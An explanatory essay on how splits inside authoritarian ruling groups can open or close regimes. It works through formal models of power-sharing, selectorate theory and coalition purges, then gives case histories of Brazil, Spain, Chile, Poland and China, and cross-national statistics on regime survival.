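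A ruler's promises to his allies are hard to enforce because a dictatorship has no independent court to hold him to them. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) cites a count in which about two thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. In practice, allies can restrain a leader only by threatening to remove him.

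Milan Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, modelled how that threat weakens. The leader can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, and they can only partly observe what he does. Suppose each ally gets 5 a year while the leader keeps to their bargain and 2 if he is quietly taking their power. A successful coup restores the 5, and a failed one leaves each ally with −10. At first, a coup would succeed nine times in ten, so attempting one is worth 3.5. That is more than the allies get under a cheating leader but less than they get under an honest one. They therefore act only if they think he is more likely than not to be cheating, and a new commander of the palace guard is not enough to convince them of that.

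The leader then takes over the security service, which lowers the chance of a successful coup to 0.7 and the value of attempting one to 0.5. Even if the allies are by now certain that he has cheated them, they put up with it because 2 a year is still better than 0.5.

Svolik (2012) separated the problem of authoritarian power-sharing, which is the conflict between a leader and his allies, from the problem of authoritarian control, which is the threat from the population at large. He also distinguished contested dictatorships, in which allies can still credibly threaten the leader, from established ones, in which the leader has become too strong for that. If Svolik is right, the period when a split could help outsiders may end before most insiders realize they have a grievance.

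Councils, parties and legislatures can help insiders watch the leader. Gehlbach and colleagues work through a model by the economist Roger Myerson in which a leader needs two notables to fight off challengers. Suppose he values survival at 5 and has promised each notable 2. He is sure to survive with both on his side and has a 70 percent chance with only one. Paying both leaves him with 1. If he cheats one of them and the other never hears of it, he can expect 0.7 × 5 − 2 = 1.5, so he cheats. The notables can foresee this, so they have less reason to help him.

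A council can keep the leader from cheating his notables by letting each learn how he has treated the other. If he cheats one, both withdraw their support and he falls, so he pays both. The council makes the leader safer by making him easier to punish. But Boix and Svolik (2009) argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that such institutions work only when the leader's allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Without that threat, council members would learn that the leader had cheated one of them but could do nothing about it.

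### What an insider's loyalty costs

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published in 2003, explains why a leader who depends on very few people may have more power over them than they have over the leader. An insider who helps a challenger take power has no guarantee of keeping a place afterwards, because the new leader can choose a different coalition from among everyone who is eligible.

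Gehlbach and colleagues present a simple version. Let W be the size of the winning coalition, S the size of the selectorate and R the government's revenue. A challenger who spends everything on his coalition can offer each member R/W. A defector's chance of being among the W people the challenger finally keeps is W/S, so the offer is worth R/W × W/S = R/S. The leader can prevent defections by paying each member of his coalition R/S, and he keeps the remaining R(1 − W/S).

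The following two cases have the same revenue and the same ten-person coalition. They differ only in how many other people could replace the coalition's members.

| | Selectorate of 1,000 | Selectorate of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coalition | 10 | 10 |
| Challenger's best offer to each member | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that a defector keeps a place | 1% | 50% |
| What the offer is worth, and what the leader must pay | 1 | 50 |
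| What the leader keeps | 990 | 500 |

If a leader needs ten insiders and can choose them from a thousand candidates, each insider accepts a payment of 1 while the leader keeps 990, because anyone who defects will probably end up with nothing. With only twenty candidates, the leader must pay each insider 50. A small coalition is therefore cheaper to keep obedient when its members are easier to replace. Gehlbach and colleagues use this to explain why leaders who become more personalist can rob even their inner circle and stay in power.

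The leader's advantage depends on the challenger being unable to make a believable promise. If a challenger could guarantee every defector a place, his offer would be worth the full 100, and the leader would have to spend all his revenue to match it. Rulers may also influence who the insiders are. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) lists appointing loyalists to jobs that require competence among the common patterns of dictatorship.

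In this model, people who are eligible for the coalition but outside it are unlikely to win a protected share in decisions by supporting a challenger. They currently get nothing, so they will support him for any reward at all. He therefore doesn't need to offer them much, and once in power he can drop them as easily as he can drop anyone else.

The simple version of the model assumes that all coalition members get the same reward and that a new leader picks people by personal affinity, whatever their skills. But an insider who alone knows how to run something vital can't be replaced from a large pool of candidates. How much a leader would have to give members of a controlling group to keep them loyal therefore depends on how easily the leader could replace them.

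### Why insiders remove one another

In selectorate theory, the leader faces one challenger at a time. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models what happens when any group of insiders can unite against the others. The result depends on the fact that the survivors of a purge can't commit not to purge again.

In one model, each member of the ruling group has some amount of power and wants the largest possible share of a fixed prize, which the survivors divide in proportion to their power. Any subgroup with more power than the rest combined can eliminate the rest. A ruling coalition is stable if it contains no smaller stable group that can eliminate the rest and whose members would all prefer to do so.

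In a group of four insiders with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest is vulnerable because the other three have a combined power of 12 and can eliminate him. They will do so only if they can trust one another afterwards. Here they can, because no two of them would combine against the third. If 3 and 4 eliminated 5, 4 would then eliminate 3, so 3 refuses to join. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason. Eliminating 10 raises the other three's shares of the prize from about 14, 18 and 23 percent to 25, 33 and 42 percent.

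The member with 10 units of power can't save himself by finding two partners among the others. Nobody will join him, because he is stronger than any two of them combined (at most 4 and 5) and could eliminate both partners later. Acemoglu and colleagues suggested that Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief, was in this position when other members of the Politburo removed him after Stalin's death. In a footnote, Gehlbach and colleagues add that the group is stable if it also includes a member with 20, whom they liken to Stalin. On this account, Beria was safe only while Stalin was alive. The other four members have more power combined than the member with 20 (22 to 20), but the member with 10 won't help remove him because he would be the next victim.

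Nobody in the model gains by sharing with a newcomer, since the prize is fixed and the group can only shrink. But we can use the same arithmetic to work out what an insider in danger could offer to people outside. Suppose the member with a power of 10 recruits an outsider with a power of 6. Together they could eliminate the other three members, 16 to 12. The insider could then eliminate the newcomer, who can foresee this and has good reason to refuse. An outsider with a power of 20 would be much safer. Admitting that person would produce the same stable group of five that included Stalin, and the insider would survive as its second strongest member. An outsider strong enough to be safe inside the group is thus also strong enough to dominate it, and an insider may not want to take that risk.

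Insiders may refuse newcomers who would benefit them. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a later model by Acemoglu and co-authors in which the current decision makers also choose who will make decisions in the future. For example, a ruling council of five might gain from admitting four merchants. But if the resulting nine would then vote to admit forty more, the original five would lose control, so they reject the four. They would accept the merchants if they could reliably prevent further admissions.

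### Repression that reassures insiders

In Svolik's model, strong insiders help outsiders to the extent that they keep the leader from ruling alone. But they may also demand that he exclude everyone else. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview that Fortune republished in July 2026, José Kaire (2026) explains how this demand could turn a reform into a crackdown.

In this model, the reform is economic. When a dictator privatizes state companies and opens the country to trade and investment, party officials and officers worry that a new business class or opposition leaders will force their way into the system. The dictator needs to reassure these insiders only if they are strong enough to stage a coup. The United States and other foreign supporters of open markets could punish him for abandoning the reform, so he represses the opposition instead to show insiders that he will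 still protect their position.

Kaire, a political scientist at Arizona State University, first tested the idea across many countries in *Compensating Autocratic Elites* (2019), and found that economic liberalization was associated with more repression where the elite could credibly rebel. His book, *The Road to Repression* (2025), draws on cases from Latin America, Southeast Asia and West Africa. He argues that Mexican presidents compensated the party elite for accepting reforms by turning on an opposition they had long tolerated. He also reports that human rights abuses increased after liberalization in Malaysia and Senegal.

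It is unclear how common the pattern is. In the interview, Kaire first says that about half of all autocracies that opened their economies showed it, and later says he estimated that most did. A statistical association can't establish why any particular leader ordered a crackdown, and the balance of power between a dictator and his inner circle is hard to measure from outside. Privatization is also not a political opening, so these findings don't show that softliners who extend civil liberties will end up repressing people. They do suggest that a leader facing disagreement over reform can keep the reform but move closer to the hardliners on repression.

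Reassurance of this kind carries a risk for the leader. Gehlbach and colleagues note that a ruler who relies on the army for repression gives it the means to demand concessions and perhaps to overthrow him. Kaire sees another option for leaders in China, where the government has promoted AI firms aligned with Xi Jinping's priorities while disciplining more independent technology entrepreneurs. A new elite that owes its success to the leader could give him another base of support and more freedom in dealing with the old elite. Kaire thinks nobody yet knows how far this goes. If it happened, some outsiders would join the ruling group, but they would depend on the leader who admitted them.

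### Conditions for unity, purge and an appeal outside

A divided group is likely to stay together if every faction does better in office than out of it and no faction gains much by excluding another. Fear can also keep a group together. For example, insiders with powers of 3, 4 and 5 leave one another alone because whoever helped with a purge might be the next victim. Unity is more durable if insiders can see how the leader treats each of them and can still punish him. When they can do neither, they may look united only because objecting has become too dangerous.

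The models predict a purge when one faction can win with the support of insiders alone and will not need the losers later. A purge is more attractive if the spoils are worth more when fewer people share them, as in a personal ruler's clique, and if replacements are plentiful. The winners must also be able to trust one another once the losers have gone. The example of the four insiders shows that this need for trust can make the strongest member the target.

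A faction appeals to outsiders only under further conditions. As in the threshold model, it must be too weak to win alone, and outsiders must be able to make up the difference. It must also expect to do badly if it gives in. Officers are an exception, since they may hand over power just to keep the army together. In other regimes, outsiders need enough power afterwards to stop their new partners from discarding them. Under Meng, Paine and Powell's (2023) definition of power-sharing, a deal that distributes money or posts doesn't share power unless it also creates consequences for a ruler who breaks it. Where institutions are too weak to impose those consequences, challengers can still secure a share of power if they have coercive means of their own.

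But a ruler also has the most reason to exclude armed outsiders. *The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma* (2020) gives the example of Angola, where rival factions had to fight for power because Portugal had refused to grant independence. The faction that controlled the government at independence knew that excluding its rivals would almost certainly mean continued rebellion. But sharing power would have let those rivals attempt a coup from inside, the more immediate danger.

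## Case histories of splits that opened a regime and splits that did not

In the models, softliners look for allies outside the ruling group when they can't win alone. Between 1974 and 1989, softliners in Brazil, Spain, Chile, Poland and China also had to keep the army from crushing them and their new allies. In the first four countries, the opening led to an elected government. In China, the leading softliner lost his post within weeks, and the army fired on the crowds.

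### Brazil, 1974–1985

General Ernesto Geisel became Brazil's president in March 1974, ten years after the coup that brought the military to power. His closest adviser was Golbery do Couto e Silva, a retired general who headed his civilian staff. Hagopian (2015) writes in *Brazil's Transition* that softliners like them feared the armed forces would lose civilian support unless somebody restrained the hardliners' power to repress.

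Geisel opened the regime partly to control the army. According to the Arab Reform Initiative, he feared that the quarrel between factions would destroy the integrity of the armed forces. Suzeley Kalil Mathias, who compared his speeches with the circumstances in which he gave them, suggests that he mainly wanted to restore the chain of command. By 1974 the army had almost destroyed Brazil's armed left, but the intelligence units that had hunted it kept arresting and torturing people, often with little supervision from the generals who nominally commanded them.

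Signs of an opening appeared before Geisel took office. *Telegram 1850 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* mentions a meeting between Golbery and Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist whose visit to Rio introduced the term "decompression" to local politics. Church leaders met Geisel's representatives and were cautiously hopeful afterward.

But Geisel was also prepared to let killings continue. *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Colby to Secretary of State Kissinger* (Colby, 1974) describes a meeting two weeks after the inauguration. The outgoing head of army intelligence told Geisel that his service had summarily executed about 104 people in the past year or so and wanted to continue the executions. After thinking about it over the weekend, Geisel told General João Figueiredo, who ran the national intelligence service, that the policy should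 continue, but only for "dangerous subversives". The two agreed that Figueiredo must approve each execution.

The memorandum is a second-hand account, and its source is unknown because the CIA has kept parts of it secret. It damaged Geisel's reputation as a benevolent reformer when the researcher Matias Spektor made it public in 2018. Paiva (2018) called it the first document to connect Geisel and Figueiredo with orders to execute prisoners. If it is accurate, Geisel's first move against the security apparatus was to take over its decisions about whom to kill, which fits Mathias's view of his aims.

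Brazil's military had kept Congress, regular elections and an official opposition party. After seven years of double-digit growth, President Geisel expected to win the relatively free elections of November 1974. The opposition, which had considered disbanding in 1972, won 16 of the 22 Senate seats at stake and raised its share of the lower house from 28 to 44 percent. The sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso, an opposition leader who later became president, attributed the result more to a campaign about wages than to popular desire for democracy. The opposition continued to compete in elections even as the government repeatedly rewrote the electoral rules.

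Opposition to torture also grew. In October 1975 the journalist Vladimir Herzog died in army custody in São Paulo. According to Hagopian, a joint Catholic and Jewish service for him in the city's cathedral became the first mass protest against the regime. After a worker, Manuel Fiel Filho, died under torture in 1976, Geisel dismissed the general who commanded the army in the region. The earlier outcry probably made this dismissal easier to defend, but Geisel's authority over the army made it possible.

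Marinho and Oliveira (2015), in *O governo Geisel (1974-1979)*, compare the memoirs of three generals from the centre of this conflict: Geisel, his army minister Sylvio Frota, and Hugo Abreu, who headed his military staff. Geisel recalled fighting on two fronts. He stripped some opposition politicians of their political rights because he would otherwise have lost support among the army's hardliners. Kaire similarly argues that in Mexico the opposition suffered for the sake of the president's standing with his own side.

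The decisive clash was over who would succeed Geisel, who wanted Figueiredo. Frota thought the opening was premature and believed communists had infiltrated the government. By 1977, Abreu had heard that more than eighty members of Congress backed Frota for the presidency, though Frota denied wanting it. Geisel later admitted that if most of the army had demanded Frota, he could only have washed his hands of the matter.

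Geisel prevented this by transferring generals loyal to Frota, arranging for army and air force officers to defend the seat of government, and dismissing Frota on 12 October 1977. Frota summoned the army's High Command, but the government kept generals from attending. A few days later, Abreu told Geisel that Frota had controlled most of the troops in Brasília and could have surrounded the palace, cut its communications and announced that he was president. Several officers urged Frota to resist. By his own account, he answered that the president had the right to dismiss him and that it was up to the army's top generals to begin any illegal move, which none of them did.

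In terms of the threshold model, enough officers may have been willing to join a coup, but Geisel prevented the meeting where they could have learned this. He could also rely on the many officers who cared little about either faction and obeyed whoever was at the top of the hierarchy.

How close Brazil came to a coup is uncertain. Researchers lack official records and have had to rely on memoirs, as *Each Memory, a History* points out. Marinho and Oliveira find that Geisel plays the episode down while Frota makes it epic. Abreu had a grievance of his own, having left the government in January 1978 over Figueiredo's nomination. But Geisel admits to the precautions, and he is unlikely to have taken them without a real threat.

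Outsiders played almost no part in Frota's defeat, but they became more important under Figueiredo, who took office in 1979 and continued the opening. In 1981 a bomb killed an army intelligence sergeant in a car outside a concert in Rio. He and a captain had apparently come to attack the audience. In 1982, Hagopian writes, opposition parties won ten governorships, in states with three fifths of the electorate. Millions of people demonstrated in 1984 for a direct presidential election. The military did not interfere, but Congress narrowly failed to pass the necessary amendment.

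Brazil's military regime had packed the Electoral College that would choose the next president. Its party then nominated Paulo Maluf, whom many of its politicians disliked so much that they defected to Tancredo Neves, the moderate opposition candidate. Neves won in January 1985 but fell ill before he could take office. José Sarney, who had led the regime's party until a few months earlier, became president.

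### Spain, 1975–1981

When General Francisco Franco died in November 1975, his chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, inherited a dictatorship and its army. In July 1976 the king appointed Adolfo Suárez as prime minister. Suárez had run the Movement, Franco's official political organization. The king needed a source of authority other than Franco to keep his throne, and Suárez needed one to have a career in elected politics.

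Spain's transition to democracy looks more predictable now than it did at the time. Di Palma (1990) recalls in *To Craft Democracies* that in the first two years after Franco's death, experts either withheld judgment or offered mostly bleak scenarios. The country had grown richer and more European, which seemed to favour democracy. But the old regime was still in place, faced no serious crisis and had carefully arranged its own succession.

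Suárez used the regime's own institutions to dismantle it. In November 1976 Franco's parliament voted by 425 to 59 to replace itself with an elected one, and a referendum approved the change the next month. Share and Mainwaring (1986), in *Transiciones via transacción*, stress his control of the timetable. He granted limited amnesties, then secured the constitutional change, and dissolved Franco's political institutions only shortly before the June 1977 election. By taking one step at a time, reformers could keep everyone who stood to lose from opposing them at once.

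Nearly the whole Francoist elite had accepted democratization on condition that the Communist Party stayed illegal, and at first the moderate opposition went along with this. Suárez legalized the party anyway in April 1977. The navy minister resigned, and the army's senior generals announced their disgust but obeyed. Share and Mainwaring note that Suárez had considerable popular support by then.

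In return, the Communists accepted the monarchy and the national flag, and their participation made the election more credible. In October 1977 they and the Socialists signed the Moncloa Pacts, which included wage restraint during an economic crisis. Di Palma thinks this kind of negotiated reform, between democrats and interests from the old regime, was crucial to Spain's success.

The elected government still did not have secure control of the army. Most senior officers had served Franco, and many blamed democracy for killings by the Basque separatist group ETA. On 23 February 1981 Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 civil guards into parliament, where deputies were choosing a successor to Suárez, who had resigned. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets. The plotters told other officers that the king approved. The claim was plausible because one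 of them, General Alfonso Armada, had spent years in the king's household.

The armoured division near Madrid was essential to the plan. Its commander, General José Juste, telephoned the palace and asked for Armada, who was supposed to be at the king's side. An official replied that Armada was not there and that nobody expected him. Juste concluded that the king was not behind the coup, and he and the Madrid regional commander, General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, called back units that had started to move.

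The king then telephoned the generals in charge of Spain's military regions, some of whom were waiting to see who would win. Because he was calling all of them, a general who favored the coup now had reason to expect that few others would join him. Soon after one in the morning, the king appeared on television in uniform, so his message also reached the junior officers whom a sympathetic general would have needed. Milans withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around noon.

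The plotters also disagreed with one another. Armada went to parliament around midnight and proposed a cabinet under his leadership with members from several parties. Tejero wanted a military government and turned him away after learning that the cabinet would include Socialists and Communists.

Officers paid attention to the king's calls because many of them would have obeyed him whether he opposed the coup or backed it. Quintana Lacaci is said to have told the defence minister afterwards that he would have sent out his troops if the king had ordered it. Spaniards' protection therefore depended largely on the king's own decision. Most people stayed at home and listened to the radio that night, and the huge demonstrations for democracy took place four days later.

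Several plotters claimed that the king had known of their plans, and historians disagree about whether his complaints about Suárez had encouraged Armada. Even if they had, the generals learned from his calls on the night of the coup that he did not support it.

### Chile, 1988

General Augusto Pinochet defeated a softliner in Chile's four-man junta in 1978. Gustavo Leigh, the air force's representative, had publicly called for a timetable for returning to civilian rule. The other commanders sided with Pinochet and expelled Leigh, and most of the air force's generals left with him. Leigh had no civilian allies, since the junta had outlawed or suspended political parties and he had been among the fiercest leaders of the 1973 coup.

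Ten years later, Leigh's successor, General Fernando Matthei, helped stop Pinochet. The constitution of 1980 required the commanders to nominate a president in 1988 and let voters accept or reject the nominee. The commanders chose Pinochet, who expected to win. Matthei, Admiral José Merino of the navy and General Rodolfo Stange of the national police didn't want the opposition to govern, but they wanted the constitution to survive. They could not expect anyone to respect it later if Pinochet ignored it the first time it went against him.

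A few years before Chile's transition to democracy, most observers would have thought it unlikely. Gillespie's *From Authoritarian Crises to Democratic Transitions*, written after Brazil and Uruguay had installed civilian presidents in 1985, treated Chile as a stalemate and used it as a control case to help explain why its neighbours had changed. Uruguay's rulers, like Chile's, had held a plebiscite on a new constitution in 1980, but voters rejected their plan for a limited democracy.

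Chile's opposition faced much the same dilemma as Brazil's, because taking part in the plebiscite might legitimize the regime's constitution. It chose to compete, registered voters, sent observers to polling stations and organized its own count. On 5 October 1988 about 56 percent of valid votes went against Pinochet. The government released early partial results that favoured him and then delayed the rest. Meanwhile the opposition's figures spread. Sergio Onofre Jarpa, a conservative leader and former interior minister, acknowledged on television that Pinochet was losing. Shortly after midnight, Matthei told reporters as he arrived at the palace that the opposition had won.

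At the meeting, according to Matthei, Pinochet asked the commanders to sign a decree giving him emergency powers. Matthei refused, and the other two didn't support it either. Declassified American intelligence reports also describe Pinochet as furious and prepared to use troops to overturn the result. Participants had good reason afterwards to exaggerate their resistance, so the details of the meeting are less certain than its outcome. But Matthei had made his statement to the reporters before the meeting, and it would have been very hard for him to take it back.

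Pinochet still commanded the army, the largest of the services, and could in principle have used it without the others. But the army would have been acting alone and against his own constitution, on a night when much of the country already knew the result. Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan, in *Actors and Contexts*, distinguish the military as a government from the military as an institution. Officers who think of the armed forces as a permanent institution may decide that ruling would damage it more than leaving power. Chile's officers lost little by leaving, since the constitution protected many of their powers and let Pinochet remain head of the army after he gave up the presidency in 1990.

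The opposition's votes mattered because someone in the ruling group other than Pinochet had a reason to respect them. The parallel count then made it hard for him to dispute the result, even among his colleagues.

### Poland, 1988–1989

In December 1981, General Wojciech Jaruzelski suppressed Solidarity, Poland's independent trade union, by imposing martial law. He still led the ruling party in 1988, and his interior minister, General Czesław Kiszczak, ran the police. They became Poland's most important softliners, largely because their economic policy had failed.

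The government needed to raise prices and restrain wages. In a referendum in November 1987, a programme of reform and hardship won the support of most people who voted, but not the required majority of all eligible voters. The government raised prices early in 1988, and strikes broke out that spring and again in August. The police could not make everyone else work harder or accept lower living standards by arresting strikers.

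At the end of August, Kiszczak met Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, and offered talks if the strikes ended. Wałęsa persuaded the strikers to return to work, though many of the younger ones were reluctant. This gave the government evidence that he could restrain the radicals on his own side, as moderates must in Przeworski's game.

Hardliners in the party opposed making Solidarity legal again. At a meeting of the party's Central Committee in January 1989, Jaruzelski, Kiszczak, the defence minister and the prime minister threatened to resign, and the committee gave way. The hardliners had no obvious way to respond, because their opponents commanded the army and the police. They also could not expect help from Moscow, because Mikhail Gorbachev was pursuing his own reforms there.

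The government and the opposition negotiated from February to April in the Round Table talks. Under the pact, Solidarity could compete for 35 percent of the seats in the lower house and for every seat in a new Senate. The ruling party and its allies kept the other 65 percent of the lower house, and both sides expected Jaruzelski to take the new office of president. The government hoped that Solidarity, once inside parliament, would share the blame for unpopular economic measures.

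The election began on 4 June. After two rounds, Solidarity had won every lower-house seat open to it and 99 of the 100 Senate seats. Thirty-five prominent regime candidates ran unopposed on a separate national list, but voters could cross out their names, and 33 failed to get a majority. The rulers had not expected this result, whether they had made a mistake or knowingly run a risk.

The Communists could have annulled the election, but they would have lost the partner they needed and probably faced new strikes. The regime's guaranteed majority depended on two small parties that had followed the Communists for decades. In August these parties changed sides, and Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Solidarity adviser, became prime minister. Communists remained for a time as president and as ministers of defence and the interior, so the army and police had less to fear from the change of government.

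### China, 1989

On the day Poland voted, Chinese soldiers were clearing the centre of Beijing. The protests had begun in April after the death of Hu Yaobang, a reformist party leader whom the elders had forced out in 1987. Zhao Ziyang, his successor as general secretary, wanted to talk to the students and soften an official editorial that had condemned their movement as "turmoil". He also favoured a freer press and more open government, but did not propose competitive elections. Li Peng, the prime minister, wanted to stop the protests.

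The sources for the quarrel between Zhao Ziyang and Li Peng are disputed. *The Tiananmen Papers* (2001) contains what an anonymous compiler presented as records of leadership meetings. The American scholars who edited it thought the material credible, but outside researchers have not been able to inspect the originals, and some doubt the transcripts of the elders' conversations. Zhao's memoirs, which he recorded secretly under house arrest, appeared in 2009, and a diary attributed to Li began circulating in 2010. Each man had reason to blame the other, so the points on which their accounts agree are more reliable than either man's description of his own motives.

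According to both accounts, Deng Xiaoping made the final decision. Deng, then 84, was not a member of the party's top committee, but he chaired the commission that controlled the army. On 17 May he met the committee at his home and supported martial law. *The Tiananmen Papers* describes a divided vote within the committee, while Zhao insisted that it held no formal vote. Zhao refused to carry out the decision. Before dawn on 19 May, in his last public appearance, he went to see the students on Tiananmen Square and told them that he had come too late.

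By then perhaps a million people had joined demonstrations in Beijing. Zhao had far more visible support than Suárez or Geisel had, but he couldn't use it to bargain. Students had started a hunger strike on 13 May, just before Gorbachev arrived on a state visit. Officials sympathetic to Zhao asked the students to leave the square in time for the welcoming ceremony, but they stayed. The movement had several competing groups of leaders, and none could promise that everyone would go home. This undermined Zhao's argument that conciliation would restore order.

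In remarks that circulated inside the party in April, Deng also said that concessions in Poland had only led to further demands. This argument must have become more persuasive to other elders as the crowds grew. Many of them had suffered during the Cultural Revolution and feared disorder.

Zhao was formally first vice-chairman of the military commission, but troops took orders from Deng and his ally Yang Shangkun. When the first units moved toward the centre on 20 May, crowds surrounded their trucks and persuaded or forced them to stop. For two weeks it was unclear whether the army would try again. Seven retired senior officers signed a letter asking the army to stay out of the city. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters.

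These refusals did not spread. The high command replaced Xu, and his army later took part in the assault. In Spain in 1981, an officer with doubts could call the palace and learn that the king opposed the coup, whereas a Chinese officer who called his superiors would have learned that Deng, Yang and the party leadership all expected him to obey. Zhao had disappeared from public view, and no one else of comparable rank told the army to stop.

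Some of Zhao's supporters collected signatures for an emergency session of the national legislature, which might have challenged martial law. The legislature's chairman, Wan Li, was travelling in North America. When he returned, the leadership diverted him to Shanghai, and on 27 May he publicly endorsed martial law. The elders had meanwhile chosen Jiang Zemin, the party chief in Shanghai, to replace Zhao.

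On the night of 3 June the army forced its way into the city, firing on people in its path. It killed at least several hundred, and some estimates are much higher. Zhao lived under house arrest until he died in 2005.

### Outside support and control of force

The table sets out what the softliners had in each country.

| Country | Main softliners | What outsiders supplied | Who could order troops to act | Result |
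|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Geisel, Golbery, later Figueiredo | Participation in elections, and later enough votes to win | Geisel, who removed his rival in 1977 | Civilian president in 1985 |
| Spain | Juan Carlos, Suárez | Electoral credibility, wage restraint | The king, whom most commanders obeyed | Democracy, which survived the 1981 coup attempt |
| Chile | Matthei, Merino, Stange | A majority and an independent count | Pinochet for the army, the three softliners for the other services | Pinochet left the presidency in 1990 |
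| Poland | Jaruzelski, Kiszczak | An end to strikes, possible consent to austerity | The softliners themselves | Solidarity-led government in August 1989 |
| China | Zhao | Enormous crowds, but no partner able to make a deal | Deng and Yang | Zhao's removal and the killings in Beijing |

In all four successful cases, softliners had both outside support and some check on the use of force, though the two didn't always matter at the same time. In Brazil, Geisel beat Frota by controlling appointments and troops, with hardly any help from civilians. On the night of the Spanish coup attempt, the king's phone calls to military commanders mattered more than the voters did. In both countries, control of force kept the softliners in power, while outside support had more influence on how far the opening went. Without the opposition's gains in the 1974 and 1982 elections, Geisel's project could well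 have produced a more disciplined dictatorship. Share and Mainwaring observe that the rulers lost much of their control over the process in Spain after the 1977 election and in Brazil from 1983.

Crowd size is a poor measure of outside support. Wałęsa could call off a strike, and Chile's opposition could prove that it had won. Zhao's supporters could fill the streets of Beijing, but they gave him nothing to offer Deng. This comparison can't establish that a better organized movement would have saved Zhao, because Deng might have crushed it sooner.

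Attempted openings also failed in Argentina and Greece. General Roberto Viola became Argentina's president in 1981 and tried to liberalize. Gillespie writes that Viola had little popular support and that the army commander, Leopoldo Galtieri, opposed a return to party politics. Galtieri replaced him after nine months. In Greece, Georgios Papadopoulos attempted an opening in 1973, and hardliners under Dimitrios Ioannidis removed him. Middlebrook, in *Notes on Transitions from Authoritarian Rule in Latin America and Latin Europe*, records the argument that the Greek regime lacked a popular base and that the army was split. Viola and Papadopoulos both lacked popular support and control of the army, so we can't tell from their defeats which mattered more.

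None of the five main cases includes a softliner who firmly controlled the army but had no outside help. Zhao was in the opposite position, with crowds behind him but no troops. The cases therefore leave open whether a softliner with only the army's support would open a regime; such a leader might do so alone, or might never feel the need. The five countries are also well known because of how their splits ended, so they can't be used to estimate how often a split leads to an opening.

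Whether a case counts as a successful opening also depends on when it is assessed. Middlebrook reports that in October 1980, scholars at a Wilson Center conference classed Spain as a relatively successful transition, Brazil as a liberalizing authoritarian regime, and Chile as a failed transition or continuing dictatorship. Four months later, an attempted coup in Spain put tanks on the streets of Valencia, and within ten years of the conference both Brazil and Chile had civilian presidents.

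The five cases also did not develop independently, because some rulers and opponents had watched earlier openings and learned from them. Cardoso admired the Spanish model, according to Hagopian, and Deng used Poland as a warning.

Case histories are most likely to omit quarrels that rulers settled in private. These quarrels produced no plebiscite or Round Table for historians to study, and the losers may have had good reason not to write memoirs. In the 1980s, Gillespie asked for theories that could explain why some regimes did not change. Testing such theories requires counting regimes that stayed closed after their rulers split, as well as regimes that opened without a visible split.

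## How often elite splits come first, counted across many countries

Splits inside a ruling group may have no date and leave no record, so they are much harder to count than transitions to democracy, which have a date, usually that of an election. The main cross-national studies instead count regimes or transitions, then classify the regimes by type or examine what happened shortly before they ended.

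### How long regimes last and what replaces them

Geddes sampled regimes rather than transitions, so her 163 cases, from 94 countries, include dictatorships that never opened. She counted every authoritarian regime, except monarchies, that lasted at least three years and existed in 1946 or later. She included only countries that had at least a million people and became independent before 1990. In her data, a regime ends when the dictator and his supporters lose office, or when they negotiate reasonably fair elections and a different party or person takes over.

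| | Military | Personalist | Single-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of regimes that had ended by 1998 | 8.8 years | 15.1 years | 22.7 years |
| Share of regimes still in power in 1998 | 11% | 16% | 50% |
| Average share that fell in any five-year period | 35% | 20% | 8% |

Military regimes fell more than four times as fast as single-party regimes. The true gap is probably larger, because most of the short-lived regimes Geddes left out were military. An earlier scholar, Eric Nordlinger, included them and found that military regimes lasted five years on average.

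Geddes also looked at the economy in the year before each regime fell. Income per head had grown by an average of 0.4 percent under military regimes, which is weak growth but hardly a crisis. It had shrunk by 0.5 percent under personalist regimes and by about 4 percent under single-party regimes. All 14 of the military regimes in power just before the oil crisis of the late 1970s had fallen by 1988. Over the same decade, 85 percent of the single-party regimes that did not depend on a foreign power survived.

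These figures fit her argument that a serious quarrel endangers a military regime more than it endangers any other kind of regime. But the evidence is indirect, because Geddes recorded each regime's type and when it fell, but not when its rulers split. Officers might also leave power sooner for some other reason, such as having careers to go back to.

The end of a dictatorship often brought another one. Of the 85 authoritarian regimes that ended between 1974 and the late 1990s, 34 were followed by new authoritarian regimes and 30 by democracies that still existed when Geddes wrote. Another 9 were followed by democracies that soon fell, 8 by elected governments that were unstable or excluded important groups, and 4 by rule by warlords.

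The odds of democracy depended on what kind of regime had fallen. Since 1945, 31 percent of transitions from military rule had produced stable democracies, and another 43 percent had produced democracies that were short-lived, unstable or exclusionary. Only 16 percent of breakdowns of personalist regimes led to stable democracy, while 49 percent led to a new dictatorship. Countries under military rule tended to be richer, which explains part of the difference. When Geddes controlled for economic development, the effect of regime type shrank but remained statistically significant.

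*Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) compares military governments in which senior officers can limit what the leader does with those of strongmen, who rule without such limits. The first kind tends to end peacefully and give way to democracy. Strongmen's governments seldom end this way. Insurgents, popular uprisings or foreign armies are more likely to remove them, and a new dictatorship is more likely to follow. Researchers who define military rule as any dictatorship led by an officer group the two kinds together and can reach different conclusions from the same history.

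This distinction refines the earlier finding about regime type. The important factor seems to be whether the leader's colleagues could restrain him, and we can infer little about that from a military background alone. This is also consistent with Svolik's view that a split is most useful before the leader has escaped his allies' control.

Even in collegial military regimes, though, many splits don't help outsiders. Geddes and colleagues report that leaders of military regimes lose office more often than other dictators, and that fellow officers carry out most of the removals. In each removal, one side of a split wins, usually without ending the regime.

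### Regimes where protest came first

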